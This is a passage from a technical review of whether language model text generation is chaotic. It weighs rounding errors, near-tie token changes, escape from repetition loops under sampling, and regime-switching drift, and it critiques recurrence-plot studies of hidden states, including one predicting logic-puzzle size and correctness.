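Jones found chaos in loops that feed average embeddings back into a model, but ordinary generation feeds back a single chosen token. Four explanations could account for why ordinary generation is so irregular and hard to reproduce. It may be chaotic, rounding errors may disturb it, sampling noise may knock it out of repetitive loops, or it may drift randomly and switch between a few regimes. More than one can be true, but they differ on what makes two nearly identical runs diverge and how soon.

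### Two runs from almost the same prompt

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos directly in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. They used prompts that call for long answers, such as a request to review propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They added a tiny random vector to the prompt's embeddings, let the model decode greedily, and repeated this with other random vectors. They compared the hidden states from different runs by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

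In about 90 percent of the pairs, both runs chose identical tokens at first. During this stretch, the distance between their hidden states stayed small and sometimes shrank, which gives a negative exponent. Once the runs chose different tokens, the distance jumped and soon stopped growing.

An exponential curve generally fitted these distances poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also measured the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated until two runs first choose different tokens. They treat a short time as a sign of strong chaos, much as a large Lyapunov exponent means that small gaps grow quickly.

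Jaca and colleagues also converted each sentence of the output into a vector with a separate model, and distances between these vectors grew more smoothly. But averaging over a sentence would also smooth a sudden jump, so the smoother curve is not separate evidence of exponential growth. They conclude that the model operates near the edge of chaos but accept that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of its exponent.

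### Why a jump is not exponential growth

A Lyapunov exponent describes how fast an infinitely small gap between two trajectories grows. In a chaotic system, making a small gap a thousand times smaller doesn't change its growth rate, so the gap only takes longer to become visible. Under greedy decoding, a small enough gap doesn't change the next token, because the same token still has the highest score.

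As long as the tokens agree, the disturbance also cannot build up from step to step. Later tokens can attend to the disturbed prompt, but the influence passes through at most 28 layers, however long the text becomes. Each layer may stretch the disturbance. For attention, Jaca and colleagues found that the largest stretch grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. The product of 28 such factors can be large, but it grows only as a power of the text's length. The average exponential growth rate per step therefore tends to zero as the text gets longer, so the Lyapunov exponent for infinitely small disturbances should be zero or negative.

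In the soft-token loop, by contrast, each average embedding carries the disturbance into the next pass, where all the layers can stretch it again. Farid notes that nobody has measured the corresponding exponent for ordinary generation. If the argument above is right, measurements with the text held fixed would show no chaos, and measurements with the tokens free to change would mostly show jumps.

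Ordinary generation is more like the "stable chaos" of some spiking networks than conventional chaos, because a disturbance must be larger than infinitesimal to change the path. Greedy decoding with a fixed context window must eventually repeat itself, so it cannot be chaotic forever.

### What happens when the attention window shrinks

Jaca and colleagues then limited attention to the most recent w tokens and measured how the first-divergence time changed. The result did not rise or fall steadily with w:

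| Attention window | Result |
|---|---|
| One token | The runs never separated |
| Very small | They separated almost at once |
| Intermediate | They never separated within the test |
| Large | They separated consistently, but later |

With a window of one, each token attends only to itself, so the disturbed prompt cannot affect later steps. With a very small window, the disturbed tokens make up most of the context at first. An intermediate window dilutes them with undisturbed tokens. If the first generated tokens match those from the undisturbed prompt, they soon fill the window and displace the prompt. A large window keeps the prompt in context, so the disturbance has many more chances to change a token.

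The prompt can still influence the model after it leaves the window, because a vector in one layer can pass information to a vector up to w − 1 positions later in the next layer. Through 28 layers, the influence can reach 28(w − 1) positions, or 1,372 for a window of 50. If the text is the same in both runs for longer than that, the runs become identical, apart from rounding.

The result shows that attention carries the disturbance between positions, which is expected because nothing else in a transformer could do so while the tokens agree. Jaca and colleagues take the result as evidence that attention carries chaotic growth, but the stable intermediate windows are evidence against chaos. In a chaotic system, a small gap keeps growing after its cause is gone, but here the gap disappears unless it changes a token first.

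### The disturbance compared with 16-bit rounding

The experiment used FP16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ apart. The random vectors had lengths of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ or 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the attention-window test used 10⁻⁴. All three values are smaller than the spacing, although Jaca and colleagues say a disturbance must exceed the rounding noise.

The two numbers are not directly comparable, since one is the length of a whole vector at the input and the other is the spacing of single values inside the network. Disturbances also grow quickly in the first few layers. In a separate test around a single token, the size of a disturbance in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its size at the input (fitted exponent 0.993), which rounding noise alone would not produce.

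But Jaca and colleagues define the length over the whole prompt. A prompt of 50 tokens has 76,800 embedding components, so a vector of length 4 × 10⁻⁴ changes each one by only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. FP16 values near 0.02 are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ apart. If the program adds the vector in FP16, rounding removes most changes to components of that size, and only components below about 0.004 are likely to change. The texts did separate, but the intended disturbance may not have been the cause. Repeating the experiment in 32-bit arithmetic would settle this.

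### What rounding does in a single pass

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied rounding in single forward passes, without generating text. They moved a prompt's embeddings by a small distance ε in a chosen direction and divided the resulting change in the final hidden state by ε. For a smooth function, this ratio approaches a fixed value as ε shrinks.

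In Llama-3.1-8B with 32-bit arithmetic, the ratio behaved in three ways depending on ε:

- **Signal-dominated:** at ε = 0.1, directions that the Jacobian stretches more had larger ratios, as expected.
- **Chaotic:** at ε = 10⁻¹⁰, very different directions all had similar and very large ratios.
- **Constant:** below a threshold, the output did not change in a single bit.

For one prompt, Islam and colleagues measured the threshold in 4,096 directions. It averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ and varied little, even though the Jacobian's stretching factors ranged from 615 to almost zero, so rounding sets the threshold.

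They also moved the embeddings in many tiny steps and computed the ratio of output change to step size for each. The median ratio was zero because most steps did not change the output. The mean was 3.8 million on one set of 100 prompts and 8.8 million on another. Very small jumps can produce such values, since an output change of 10⁻⁵ after a step of 10⁻¹² gives a ratio of 10 million.

Islam and colleagues call the middle regime chaotic, but in chaos the growth rate of a small gap doesn't depend on its size. Here the ratio grows as ε shrinks, as with the false exponents that rounding can create in a twin computation. Their remedy, which was to add slightly different random disturbances to many passes and average the outputs, supports this reading. A single estimate of the largest stretching factor was above 900, while averages over 100 passes were close to the true value of 615, at about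 600. The network's function is smooth at this scale, but rounding makes it look rough. The same regimes appeared at larger values of ε in 16-bit arithmetic and at smaller values in 64-bit arithmetic.

Rounding can still change the text when two tokens nearly tie. Islam and colleagues constructed a near-tie and mapped the winning token on a grid of inputs 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The winner differed in about 16 percent of neighbouring pairs, and the map broke into roughly 800 regions. Because they constructed the near-tie, the map cannot show how often near-ties occur in real text.

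### How often near ties change the text

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models run in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and the more precise FP16. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, greedy decoding produced different texts in the two formats for 49 to 100 percent of prompts. Outside the Qwen family, the median first-divergence time was 34 to 50 tokens. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, produced different texts for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. When both runs used 32-bit arithmetic, all 100 pairs of texts matched.

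Du and colleagues give the exact condition for a change of token. Let z(a) be the score of the leading token a, z(b) the score of a rival b, and δ the change that a different number format makes to a score. The rival overtakes the leader when

δ(b) − δ(a) > z(a) − z(b)

Suppose the top two tokens have scores of 2.00 and 1.98, and the new format lowers the first score by 0.015 and raises the second by 0.010. Together, these errors shift the scores by 0.025 relative to each other, which is more than the gap of 0.02, so the model chooses the second token instead of the first. If the scores were 2 and 1, the same errors would not change the choice.

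In TinyLlama, the median gap between the two leading scores was about 0.00001 where the texts separated and 5.9 at comparable steps where they did not. In 30 of the 59 cases, the leading scores were exactly equal. BF16 makes such ties common, because neighbouring values near 20 are 0.125 apart. The error in the hidden states was about the same whether or not the token changed, whereas exponential growth would make it unusually large just before the texts separate.

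Errors from earlier layers sometimes still matter. When Du and colleagues recomputed the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic at steps with a gap below 0.001, the number of identical texts rose from 41 to 63. Most of the remaining differences came from steps with a wider gap, and they attribute these to errors that had already built up. Recomputing the scores no longer helped when the processor handled eight or more requests together.

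### Precision as a test for exponential growth

Reducing the rounding error would help distinguish the two explanations. If the error grows exponentially, dividing its initial size by ten delays the separation by a fixed number of tokens, ln(10)/λ. If near ties are the cause, an error one tenth as large can change the outcome of only about a tenth as many of them, so the first divergence typically takes about ten times as many tokens to appear.

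Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are about 65,000 times smaller than in BF16. If they grew with an exponent of 0.01 per token, they would reach the size of BF16 rounding errors after ln(65,000)/0.01 ≈ 1,100 tokens, so most long answers would still separate.

Yuan and colleagues tested a reasoning model under twelve hardware settings. On a second set of mathematics problems, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer, more than 90 percent of the problems led to different texts across settings in BF16, but only 2.2 percent did in 32-bit arithmetic. The answers were long enough for the test to be meaningful. In BF16, answer length varied between settings by nearly 2,800 tokens on average.

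This is strong evidence against an exponent of even 0.01 for this model and task. But if near ties were the only cause, the figure should be lower than 2.2 percent. If each answer contained 30 points where BF16 errors could change the token, 32-bit errors would change a token in only about one answer in 2,000. The figure may be higher because errors build up within a pass, or because very close ties are more common than this simple calculation assumes.

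Texts can also stay related after they separate. In the TinyLlama test by Du and colleagues, 58 percent of the pairs reached the same final answer, although only 41 percent had identical texts. On a set of programming tasks, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical programs in the two formats only 26.2 percent of the time, but the programs passed or failed together 97.6 percent of the time.

Sampling also has thresholds, but when two runs use the same random numbers, a disturbance that lowers one token's probability by 0.001 changes the choice only about once in 1,000 steps. Runs that use different random numbers usually separate quickly whether or not the dynamics are chaotic, so their separation isn't evidence of chaos.

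### Escape from repetition loops

Sampling noise has a clearer effect when a model repeats itself. Farid compares a model in a repetition loop to a particle in a well. Random kicks occasionally push the particle out, and the chance of this falls exponentially as the well gets deeper or the kicks get weaker. In a language model, the temperature T sets the strength of the kicks, and the depth of the well is the gap Δ between the score of the token that continues the loop and that of the highest-scoring alternative.

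With only one rival, the chance of leaving the loop at a given step follows directly from the softmax function:

chance of leaving = e^(−Δ/T) / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

Take a gap of 2.33, and suppose each cycle of the loop has only one step where escape is realistic.

| Temperature | Chance of leaving per cycle | Chance of still looping after 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 3.5% | 49% |

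Farid tested this on two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. When decoding greedily for 320 tokens, each model ended in a loop on 37 of 40 prompts. The typical loop was about 22 tokens long. Because the text of a loop is known in advance, the scores saved from the greedy run give the exact probability of staying in it at any temperature. Simulated sampling matched these probabilities within the expected random error.

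The logarithm of the escape probability was close to a straight line when plotted against 1/T, and its slope typically matched the measured gap to within 7 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Farid calculated the probabilities from the same scores as the gaps, and the softmax function guarantees the straight line at low temperatures.

The measured barrier rose as loops repeated. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap in a cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. Each repetition adds another copy of the passage to the context, which makes the next repetition more likely. At T = 0.7, the rise from 2.33 to 3.63 cuts the chance of escape in the example from 3.5 to 0.56 percent per cycle. In most loops the gap then levelled off, so the model would eventually leave. In larger Pythia models, with up to 1 billion parameters,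 the barriers levelled off at higher values.

Farid let the models sample freely for 200 tokens. At T = 0.3, 68 percent of GPT-2's texts and 74 percent of Pythia's ended in a loop. At T = 0.7, at most 6 percent did, and at T = 0.9 none did. The escape account therefore explains much about generation at low temperatures but little about coherent text, which was most common at T = 0.8.

Leaving an exact loop doesn't always end the repetition. When Farid raised the temperature after detecting a loop, exact loops became rare, but 94 percent of the texts remained repetitive. Farid also gave 18 school mathematics problems to a reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B. At T = 0.2 it never looped exactly, but it kept rephrasing the same step, and 13 of its 18 answers reached the token limit. A barrier defined for one repeated sequence does not cover repetition in which the wording changes.

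### Random drift with switching regimes

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) worked at a coarser scale, recording one final-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence. They treated the series as a random process with a few regimes. Their data covered eight models and seven benchmarks according to the abstract, though the text lists eight benchmarks, and included about 9,800 trajectories with 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps.

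They first found the 40 directions in which the hidden states varied most. These accounted for about half of the variance, and the model of the drift uses only these directions. Its rule is

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + V(M_z Vᵀhₜ + b_z) + ε

Here h is the hidden state, V contains the 40 directions, z is the current regime and ε is random noise. Each regime has its own matrix M and offset b, which determine the drift. For example, in one dimension with M = −0.2 and b = 1, the state drifts toward 5, where the drift −0.2h + 1 is zero. If the regime changes and b becomes −1, the state drifts toward −5.

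A single linear rule explained 51 percent of the variance in the next hidden state, and a model with four regimes explained 68 percent on new trajectories. In a separate comparison, the full model explained 74 percent and a one-regime version explained 58 percent. Switching between regimes therefore improves the predictions, but several features of the data make the regimes hard to interpret.

The average trajectory has only about four steps, too few to show a model settling into a regime, leaving it and returning. Carson and Reisizadeh also removed small steps, which makes the remaining ones look more like jumps. They chose four regimes by sorting the errors of the single linear rule into clusters. They describe the clusters as phases of reasoning, such as breaking down a problem or assembling an answer, but differences between models, tasks or kinds of sentence could also produce them.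 The fitted rules also transferred poorly between models. A rule fitted to Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems explained 73 percent of the variance for that model and 48 percent for Mistral-7B on the same problems.

A second experiment used longer trajectories of about 50 sentences. Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation into the reasoning of two models and repeatedly measured the probability each model gave to the false claim. The values clustered near 0 and 1 and moved sharply between them. A version with three regimes predicted whether each model would end up accepting the claim, with 88 percent accuracy for one model and 85 percent for the other. This is better evidence for distinct regimes, but the researchers triggered the changes by inserting text, so the experiment does not show that a model switches regimes on its own.

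The noise term ε includes everything the linear rules don't capture, so it doesn't show that generation is random. Text generated by greedy decoding is deterministic, yet the same model would still need a large ε to describe it.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The most direct test of chaos would vary the size of the disturbance over several powers of ten, using arithmetic precise enough to keep rounding errors much smaller than the disturbance. If each tenfold reduction delays the first divergence by the same number of tokens, the gap is growing exponentially. If each tenfold reduction makes the time to first divergence about ten times longer, near ties are causing the divergence.

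Another test would be to wait until two greedy runs choose different tokens, replace the second run's token with the first run's, and let the second run continue. If a near tie caused the separation, the runs should stay together until they reach another near tie. If a growing gap in the hidden states caused it, they should separate again almost immediately.

Varying the temperature and the number format can help separate the effects of rounding from loop escapes caused by sampling noise. Rounding can change a text even under greedy decoding, and its effect depends on the format, whereas escape through sampling stops as the temperature approaches zero and hardly depends on the format. Rounding is also unlikely to break an established loop. In Du and colleagues' TinyLlama test, switching between 16-bit formats typically changed the difference between two scores by about 0.04, while the median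 barrier to leaving a loop in GPT-2 was already 2.33 by the sixth cycle.

To test the drift account, a researcher could sample many continuations from the same context and record the hidden state at the end of the next sentence. The spread of these states measures how much randomness sampling adds. If ε is much larger than this spread, the noise term includes predictable structure. The regimes would be more convincing if they improved predictions after controlling for sentence type, task and language model.

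## What do recurrence plots of hidden states show?

A recurrence plot shows when the trajectory of a single run returns close to a point it has already visited, whereas tests for chaos compare two runs that start almost identically. Jean-Pierre Eckmann and colleagues introduced these plots in 1987. *A bibliographic view on recurrence plots and recurrence quantification analyses* (Marwan, 2025) analyzed 4,563 publications that use them or related methods, on subjects including epilepsy and pipelines. The full state of a transformer with a growing context never returns, so a plot of hidden states can only show returns of an observable.

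### A recurrence plot of nine words

The simplest recurrence plots use words instead of vectors. For the text "It is five. No, no, no, it is five.", the nine words are written along both sides of a grid, and a dot appears wherever the row and column have the same word. The dashes mark the main diagonal, where each word is compared with itself.

| | it | is | five | no | no | no | it | is | five |
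|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **it** | – | | | | | | ● | | |
| **is** | | – | | | | | | ● | |
| **five** | | | – | | | | | | ● |
| **no** | | | | – | ● | ● | | | |
| **no** | | | | ● | – | ● | | | |
| **no** | | | | ● | ● | – | | | |
| **it** | ● | | | | | | – | | |
| **is** | | ● | | | | | | – | |
| **five** | | | ● | | | | | | – |

The repeated phrase "it is five" forms a diagonal line of three dots, and the three successive uses of "no" form a block. The lower left half mirrors the upper right half.

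Recurrence quantification analysis turns such patterns into numbers. The recurrence rate is the share of cells that contain a dot. Without the main diagonal, it is

RR = 12/72 ≈ 0.17

Determinism is the share of dots that lie on diagonal lines of at least a chosen length l_min. If P(l) is the number of diagonal lines of length l, then

DET = Σ l P(l), summed over l ≥ l_min, divided by the number of dots

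Each half of the grid has one diagonal line of length 3, one of length 2 and a single dot. With l_min = 2, determinism is (3 + 3 + 2 + 2)/12 ≈ 0.83.

Laminarity uses the same formula, with vertical lines instead of diagonal ones. A vertical line means that one moment resembles several successive moments, as when a system stays in one place. The first and last "no" columns each have a vertical line of length 2. The main diagonal separates the two dots in the middle column, so they don't form a line. Laminarity is therefore (2 + 2)/12 ≈ 0.33.

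Line-length entropy measures how varied the diagonal lines are:

ENTR = −Σ p(l) ln p(l)

where p(l) is the share of the counted diagonal lines that have length l. Here lengths 2 and 3 are equally common, so the entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

For words, these measures add less to ordinary text statistics than the plot suggests. Dale, Duran and Coco (2018), in *Dynamic Natural Language Processing with Recurrence Quantification Analysis*, proved that the recurrence rate, determinism and line entropy all follow from counts of words and repeated phrases. A word that occurs f times contributes f(f − 1) dots. In the example, "it", "is" and "five" contribute two dots each and "no" contributes six, so we can get the total of 12 without drawing the plot.

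Dale and colleagues also measured 5,000-word stretches of 6,408 books. In most genres, about 1 percent of word pairs were identical, and only 4 to 6 percent of those matches belonged to a repeated phrase of two or more words. This second percentage, called determinism, was highest in fairy tales, at 6.2 percent, and lowest in poetry, at 4.3 percent. Genre accounted for 13 percent of the variation in determinism. Word counts alone can therefore make recurrence measures differ between kinds of text.

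### From words to vectors

Two hidden states are almost never identical, so the researcher marks a pair when the distance d between them is at most a threshold ε:

Rᵢⱼ = 1 if d(hᵢ, hⱼ) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

**Threshold.** The threshold ε can be the same for every series, or it can be adjusted so that every plot has the same recurrence rate. Jaca and colleagues fixed the rate at 3 or 5 percent. Pham and colleagues set ε at the 10th percentile of the distances, so about 10 percent of pairs count as recurrences. A fixed rate makes series with different scales easier to compare, but a series that never returns to an earlier state will have as many dots as one that often does. Only the arrangement of the dots is then informative.

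Both groups used cosine distance, which ignores vector length and can hide differences when one component is much larger than the rest. For example, the vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a cosine distance of only 0.002, although their second components are opposite. Subtracting the average vector, (100, 0), raises the distance to 2, the maximum. A percentile threshold adjusts for the generally small distances, but if the large component varies, it can still determine which pairs count as close.

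**Minimum line length.** Some dots line up by chance. If dots covered 10 percent of a large grid at random, 19 percent of them would lie on diagonal lines of two or more, but only 2.8 percent on lines of three or more. A longer minimum excludes most of these chance lines, but also some real short repeats. In the nine-word example, raising the minimum for both diagonal and vertical lines from 2 to 3 reduces determinism from 0.83 to 0.50 and laminarity from 0.33 to 0.

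In a slowly changing series, each state is close to its immediate neighbours, so the dots form a thick band along the main diagonal. This band contains many long diagonal and vertical lines even if the trajectory never returns to an earlier state. To avoid this, researchers exclude pairs that are only a few steps apart, a range called the Theiler window. Pham and colleagues excluded only the main diagonal. In a 150-token window, pairs at most eight steps apart make up about 10 percent of all pairs, so in a smooth enough series they could fill the whole quota of dots.

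*Border effect corrections for diagonal line based recurrence quantification analysis measures* explains that the edges of a recurrence plot cut diagonal lines short, which distorts measures based on line length. Suppose a model repeats a 20-token passage exactly throughout a 150-token window, and the only dots are those that join matching positions. The diagonal lines lie 20, 40 and so on up to 140 steps from the main one, and their lengths run from 130 down to 10. Because all seven lengths differ, their entropy is ln 7 ≈ 1.95, although the text is a simple loop. Pham and colleagues read low entropy as a sign of loops or a single dominant path, and high entropy as a sign of a deep search with many stages. Without a correction, a perfect loop can look like a deep search.

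### Echo state networks

Recurrence plots of artificial networks predate large language models. Bianchi, Livi and Alippi (2016) applied them to echo state networks in *Investigating echo state networks dynamics by means of recurrence analysis*. Echo state networks are reservoir computers, like the networks in Carroll's study of permutation entropy, and their fixed connections are random.

In one test, Bianchi and colleagues fed a sine wave to a network of 50 neurons. When the connections were weak enough for the network to be stable, its recurrence plot looked like that of the sine wave. The diagonal lines were 98 steps apart in the input's plot and 101 in the network's. When they strengthened the connections, the lines in the network's plot broke into short, irregular pieces. They saw the same change with a mildly chaotic input signal.

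They then compared the longest diagonal line with an estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent across many combinations of connection and input strength. The correlation was −0.74 for the sine wave and −0.65 for the chaotic signal. In a chaotic system, two similar stretches soon separate, which keeps the diagonals short. But these correlations leave about half of the variation unexplained, even in a small network whose full state was recorded.

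Networks of this kind often predict best near the boundary between stable and unstable behaviour. Bianchi and colleagues located this boundary where the recurrence measures began to differ widely among 15 networks with the same settings but different random connections. For both inputs, the boundary from the recurrence rate was closer to the best-performing settings than the one from the exponent. The comparison somewhat favours the recurrence measures, because the study computed the exponent by averaging the eigenvalues of single-step Jacobians, not by tracking how a gap grows over many steps. The method also has no direct counterpart for a single trained language model, because it compares several random versions of a network.

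The result for the stable network matters more for language models. When a network closely follows its input, the input's recurrences also appear in the network's states. A transformer's hidden states are a function of the text, so a recurrence in them may also come from a repetition in the text.

### Plots from the first and last layers

Jaca and colleagues made recurrence plots from the first and last layers of their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using several prompts and greedy decoding. The first-layer plots consisted mostly of isolated dots, as in a plot of random noise. A hidden state in that layer is still close to the token's embedding. Repeated tokens therefore give nearly the same vector and different tokens give nearly perpendicular ones, so the plot mostly shows where tokens repeat.

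The last-layer plots contained three kinds of structure:

- **Short diagonal lines** of many different lengths appeared for all the prompts.
- **Stripes and grids** appeared in some plots. When the researchers checked the output, they found that the model had been writing numbered lists or reusing a template for its recommendations.
- **Blocks along the main diagonal** showed the hidden states staying in one region and then moving abruptly to another, often when the text changed topic.

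Features of the text therefore explain the stripes and blocks, and a reader could have found them without the hidden states. This helps confirm that the plots reflect something real. By contrast, Jaca and colleagues interpret the short diagonals as evidence that chaotic dynamics cause similar stretches of the trajectory to separate.

Chaotic systems do produce broken diagonals. Marwan, Braun and Kurths (2026), in *A synergetic perspective of analysing phase space dynamics*, describe the typical patterns: regular diagonal lines for periodic series, fragmented ones with occasional regular blocks for chaotic series, isolated dots for white noise, and larger, uneven clusters for noise in which each value resembles the last. They also give a formula for the fragments. In a chaotic system, the probability p that a diagonal line has at least length l follows

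p ∼ ε^D₂ · e^(−K₂ l)

where D₂ is the correlation dimension and K₂ is an entropy rate, here per step, which cannot exceed the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents.

But repeated phrases can produce the same exponential decline. Suppose that whenever two passages share a word, the next word also matches with probability 0.7. The share of lines that reach length l then falls by 30 percent with each extra word, which corresponds to K₂ = ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36. A random process that reuses phrases would give this value without chaos. Jaca and colleagues judged the plots by eye and did not compare them with plots of the same text's words, so the short diagonals are weak evidence of chaos. The divergence experiments on the same model suggest jumps at changed tokens rather than steady exponential growth.

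### Predicting puzzle size and correctness

Pham and colleagues carried out the most detailed recurrence study of a language model's hidden states, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as it solved logic-grid puzzles from ZebraLogic. Each puzzle has N houses and M features, such as the owner's name or the colour of the door, and the solver must use written clues to match every feature value to a house. Before any clues are applied, there are (N!)^M possible arrangements, or 8 for a 2×3 puzzle and 331,776 for a 4×4 one.

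The experiment used 40 puzzles of each of nine sizes, with 10 sampled answers per puzzle. Of the 3,600 resulting traces, 1,814 had the correct answer. Accuracy was 94 percent on the 2×3 puzzles and 2 percent on the 4×4 ones.

They computed determinism, laminarity and line entropy from the final-layer hidden states in two ways. The whole-trace version gives one value of each measure. The other version uses a 150-token window that moves forward 15 tokens at a time, so each measure becomes a time series. They summarized each series by its mean, standard deviation, linear slope and exponent from detrended fluctuation analysis, the method that Ugail and Howard applied to GPT-2. This gives 12 features, four for each measure.

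The researchers then trained two standard classifiers to predict the puzzle's size and whether the answer was correct. Logistic regression combines the features linearly, while a random forest averages many decision trees and can pick up nonlinear combinations. The researchers kept all traces of a puzzle together when splitting the data, so no classifier was tested on a puzzle from its training data.

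| Features | Classifier | Puzzle size | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common class) | – | 11.1% | 50.4% |
| Length of the trace | Random forest / logistic regression | 29.0% | 85.6% |
| Whole-trace recurrence | Random forest | 16.8% | 55.0% |
| Windowed recurrence | Logistic regression | 29.5% | 81.2% |
| Windowed recurrence | Random forest | 36.9% | 85.0% |

Windowed recurrence with a random forest predicted puzzle size 8 percentage points better than length did. The difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight rounds, but this probably overstates the certainty somewhat, because the roughly 450 traces in each round came from only about 45 puzzles, and answers to the same puzzle are not independent. With logistic regression, the 12 features did no better than length alone.

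Recurrence predicted correctness no better than length did. Both scores also look less impressive beside a rule that uses only the puzzle's size. Guessing "correct" for the five sizes the model usually solved and "incorrect" for the other four would be right for 2,800 of the 3,600 traces, or 78 percent. Much of what either method detected may therefore be the puzzle's difficulty rather than whether a particular attempt succeeded. A fairer test would compare correct and incorrect answers to the same puzzle, which is possible because each puzzle has ten samples.

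Pham and colleagues suggest that recurrence measures could tell a reasoning model when to stop early or go back. The results don't yet support this, since counting tokens predicts failure equally well. Counting tokens also takes almost no computation, while a full recurrence matrix for a trace at their limit of 32,000 tokens has about a billion entries.

### How trace length can enter the windowed features

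The 8-point gain would mean more if the windowed features were independent of length, but length can affect them in at least three ways.

First, trace length affects the slope when it is measured per window. Suppose laminarity rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in two traces, one of 1,500 tokens and one of 15,000. The short trace has 91 windows and the long one has 991, so the slope is 0.0022 per window in the short trace and 0.0002 in the long one, even though laminarity rose by the same amount.

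The fluctuation exponent has a similar problem. Successive windows share 135 of their 150 tokens, and windows up to nine places apart still overlap, so each series changes smoothly whatever the model does. In a short trace, this overlap affects most of the timescales the exponent can cover. A long trace has many more windows that don't overlap, so its exponent depends more on the text. Pham and colleagues take the importance of this exponent for laminarity as a sign that the model's stalling depends on events hundreds of tokens earlier, but overlapping windows alone would produce correlations over the first 150 tokens.

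The results also depend on how the threshold is set. If a researcher sets it once for each trace, 10 percent of the pairs in the whole trace count as recurrences. Pairs of tokens near enough to each other to fit in one window make up 28 percent of all pairs in a 1,000-token trace but only 3 percent in a 10,000-token trace. If nearby tokens tend to have the most similar hidden states, the windows of the longer trace fill up with dots, which raises determinism and laminarity. Setting the threshold separately for each window avoids this but forces every window to have the same recurrence rate.

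The correctness scores fit this explanation. Whole-trace recurrence scored 55.0 percent, barely better than always guessing the same answer. Windowed recurrence scored 85.0 percent, nearly the same as length. The windowed features may therefore have predicted correctness mainly because they encode length. But they predicted puzzle size better than length did, so they must also contain something else, or a different kind of length information. A model that combined length with recurrence would have helped to show how much, but Pham and colleagues only compared the two sets of features against each other.

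They measured each feature's importance to the random forest by shuffling its values and recording how far accuracy fell. The standard deviation of determinism was the most important feature for predicting puzzle size. They conclude that harder puzzles make a model alternate between structured repetition and its absence. However, the shuffling test shows only that the classifier uses the feature, not why the feature varies with puzzle size.

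### Would the text or a simple probe do as well?

The prompt contains the number of houses and features, so predicting a puzzle's size only tests whether the measures respond to difficulty. They could also respond to vocabulary, because a puzzle with more houses has more names to list and more clues to restate, which changes how often words and phrases recur. Pham and colleagues present their method as an alternative to analyzing text but did not compare it with any text-based measure. The word plots of Dale and colleagues would be a natural comparison, since the same 12 features can be computed from the tokens alone. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) shows that text-based measures can be sensitive enough to distinguish GPT-generated from human-written text, using how repeated strings of letters accumulate as the text gets longer.

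The other missing comparison is a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used one to predict whether a model with 4 billion parameters would solve each of 444 programming tasks. The probe used only the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. It scored a solved task higher than an unsolved one 88 percent of the time. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states, the figure was still 84 percent, compared with 66 percent for prompt length alone. The tasks and model differ from those of the recurrence study, but the result shows that a single hidden state can predict success without a time series.

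A probe can look better than it is if the text-based comparison is too weak. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the same kind of score, where 50 percent is chance, on answers to questions. A probe of the hidden states scored about 76 percent, compared with 52 percent for simple surface features of the answer and 64 percent for a classifier based on word frequencies. But a separate language model trained to read the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens scored 77 percent, so the hidden states had no clear advantage over a strong text-based classifier.

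In the puzzle study, Pham and colleagues also used only one threshold, one window length and one minimum line length, and took all the hidden states from one layer of one model. They list these limits themselves. The window length restricts what the features can detect. If a model returns to the same clue after 500 tokens, no 150-token window covers both moments, so the return leaves no dot in any window's plot.

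### Text written by groups of models

Researchers can also apply recurrence analysis to finished text, without hidden states. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) let groups of three language models write together for 100 rounds, using models from Anthropic, Google and Moonshot. The models kept no memory between rounds. They could only exchange messages and save text in a shared store, where a program gradually corrupted each entry and deleted it after about 16 rounds. The researchers prompted the models to explore and play.

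Each of the ten runs produced 75,000 to 149,000 words. Jones and Hauert split the text into 1,000-character pieces and used a separate model to turn each piece into a vector representing its meaning. They fixed the recurrence rate at 10 percent, excluded pairs close to the main diagonal with a Theiler window of 3, and counted diagonal lines of two or more points.

They first compared the machine-written text with popular and obscure human books, in blocks of 500 pieces. The machine text had higher determinism, higher line entropy and much longer diagonal lines, which means it repeated itself in longer and more varied sequences. However, the models had to keep rewriting their summaries before the store deleted them, and the analysis included every saved version, whereas a published novel doesn't include its drafts. The comparison therefore can't separate how models write from what this task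 made them save.

In their second analysis, Jones and Hauert tested whether themes lasted longer than any stored entry. For each time gap, they multiplied determinism by line entropy and compared the result with that from 100 shuffled versions of the text. The total over gaps of more than 15 rounds was above the shuffled level in all ten runs. This is reasonable evidence that later text followed sequences from much earlier text, even though nothing from that time remained in the store.

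It is weaker evidence for the "emergent culture" of the title. Several runs used the same headings in every round, such as an overview, a scene and a reflection. A recurring format creates diagonal lines even when the content changes. Format is probably not the whole explanation, since the run that filed almost all its text under round-numbered names had one of the lower totals. As in the *War and Peace* study, shuffling removes every kind of order at once, so it can't separate themes from format. Jones and Hauert say they have not yet tested whether the decaying store caused the behaviour, which would require runs without decay.

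### Repeated words or repeated computation?

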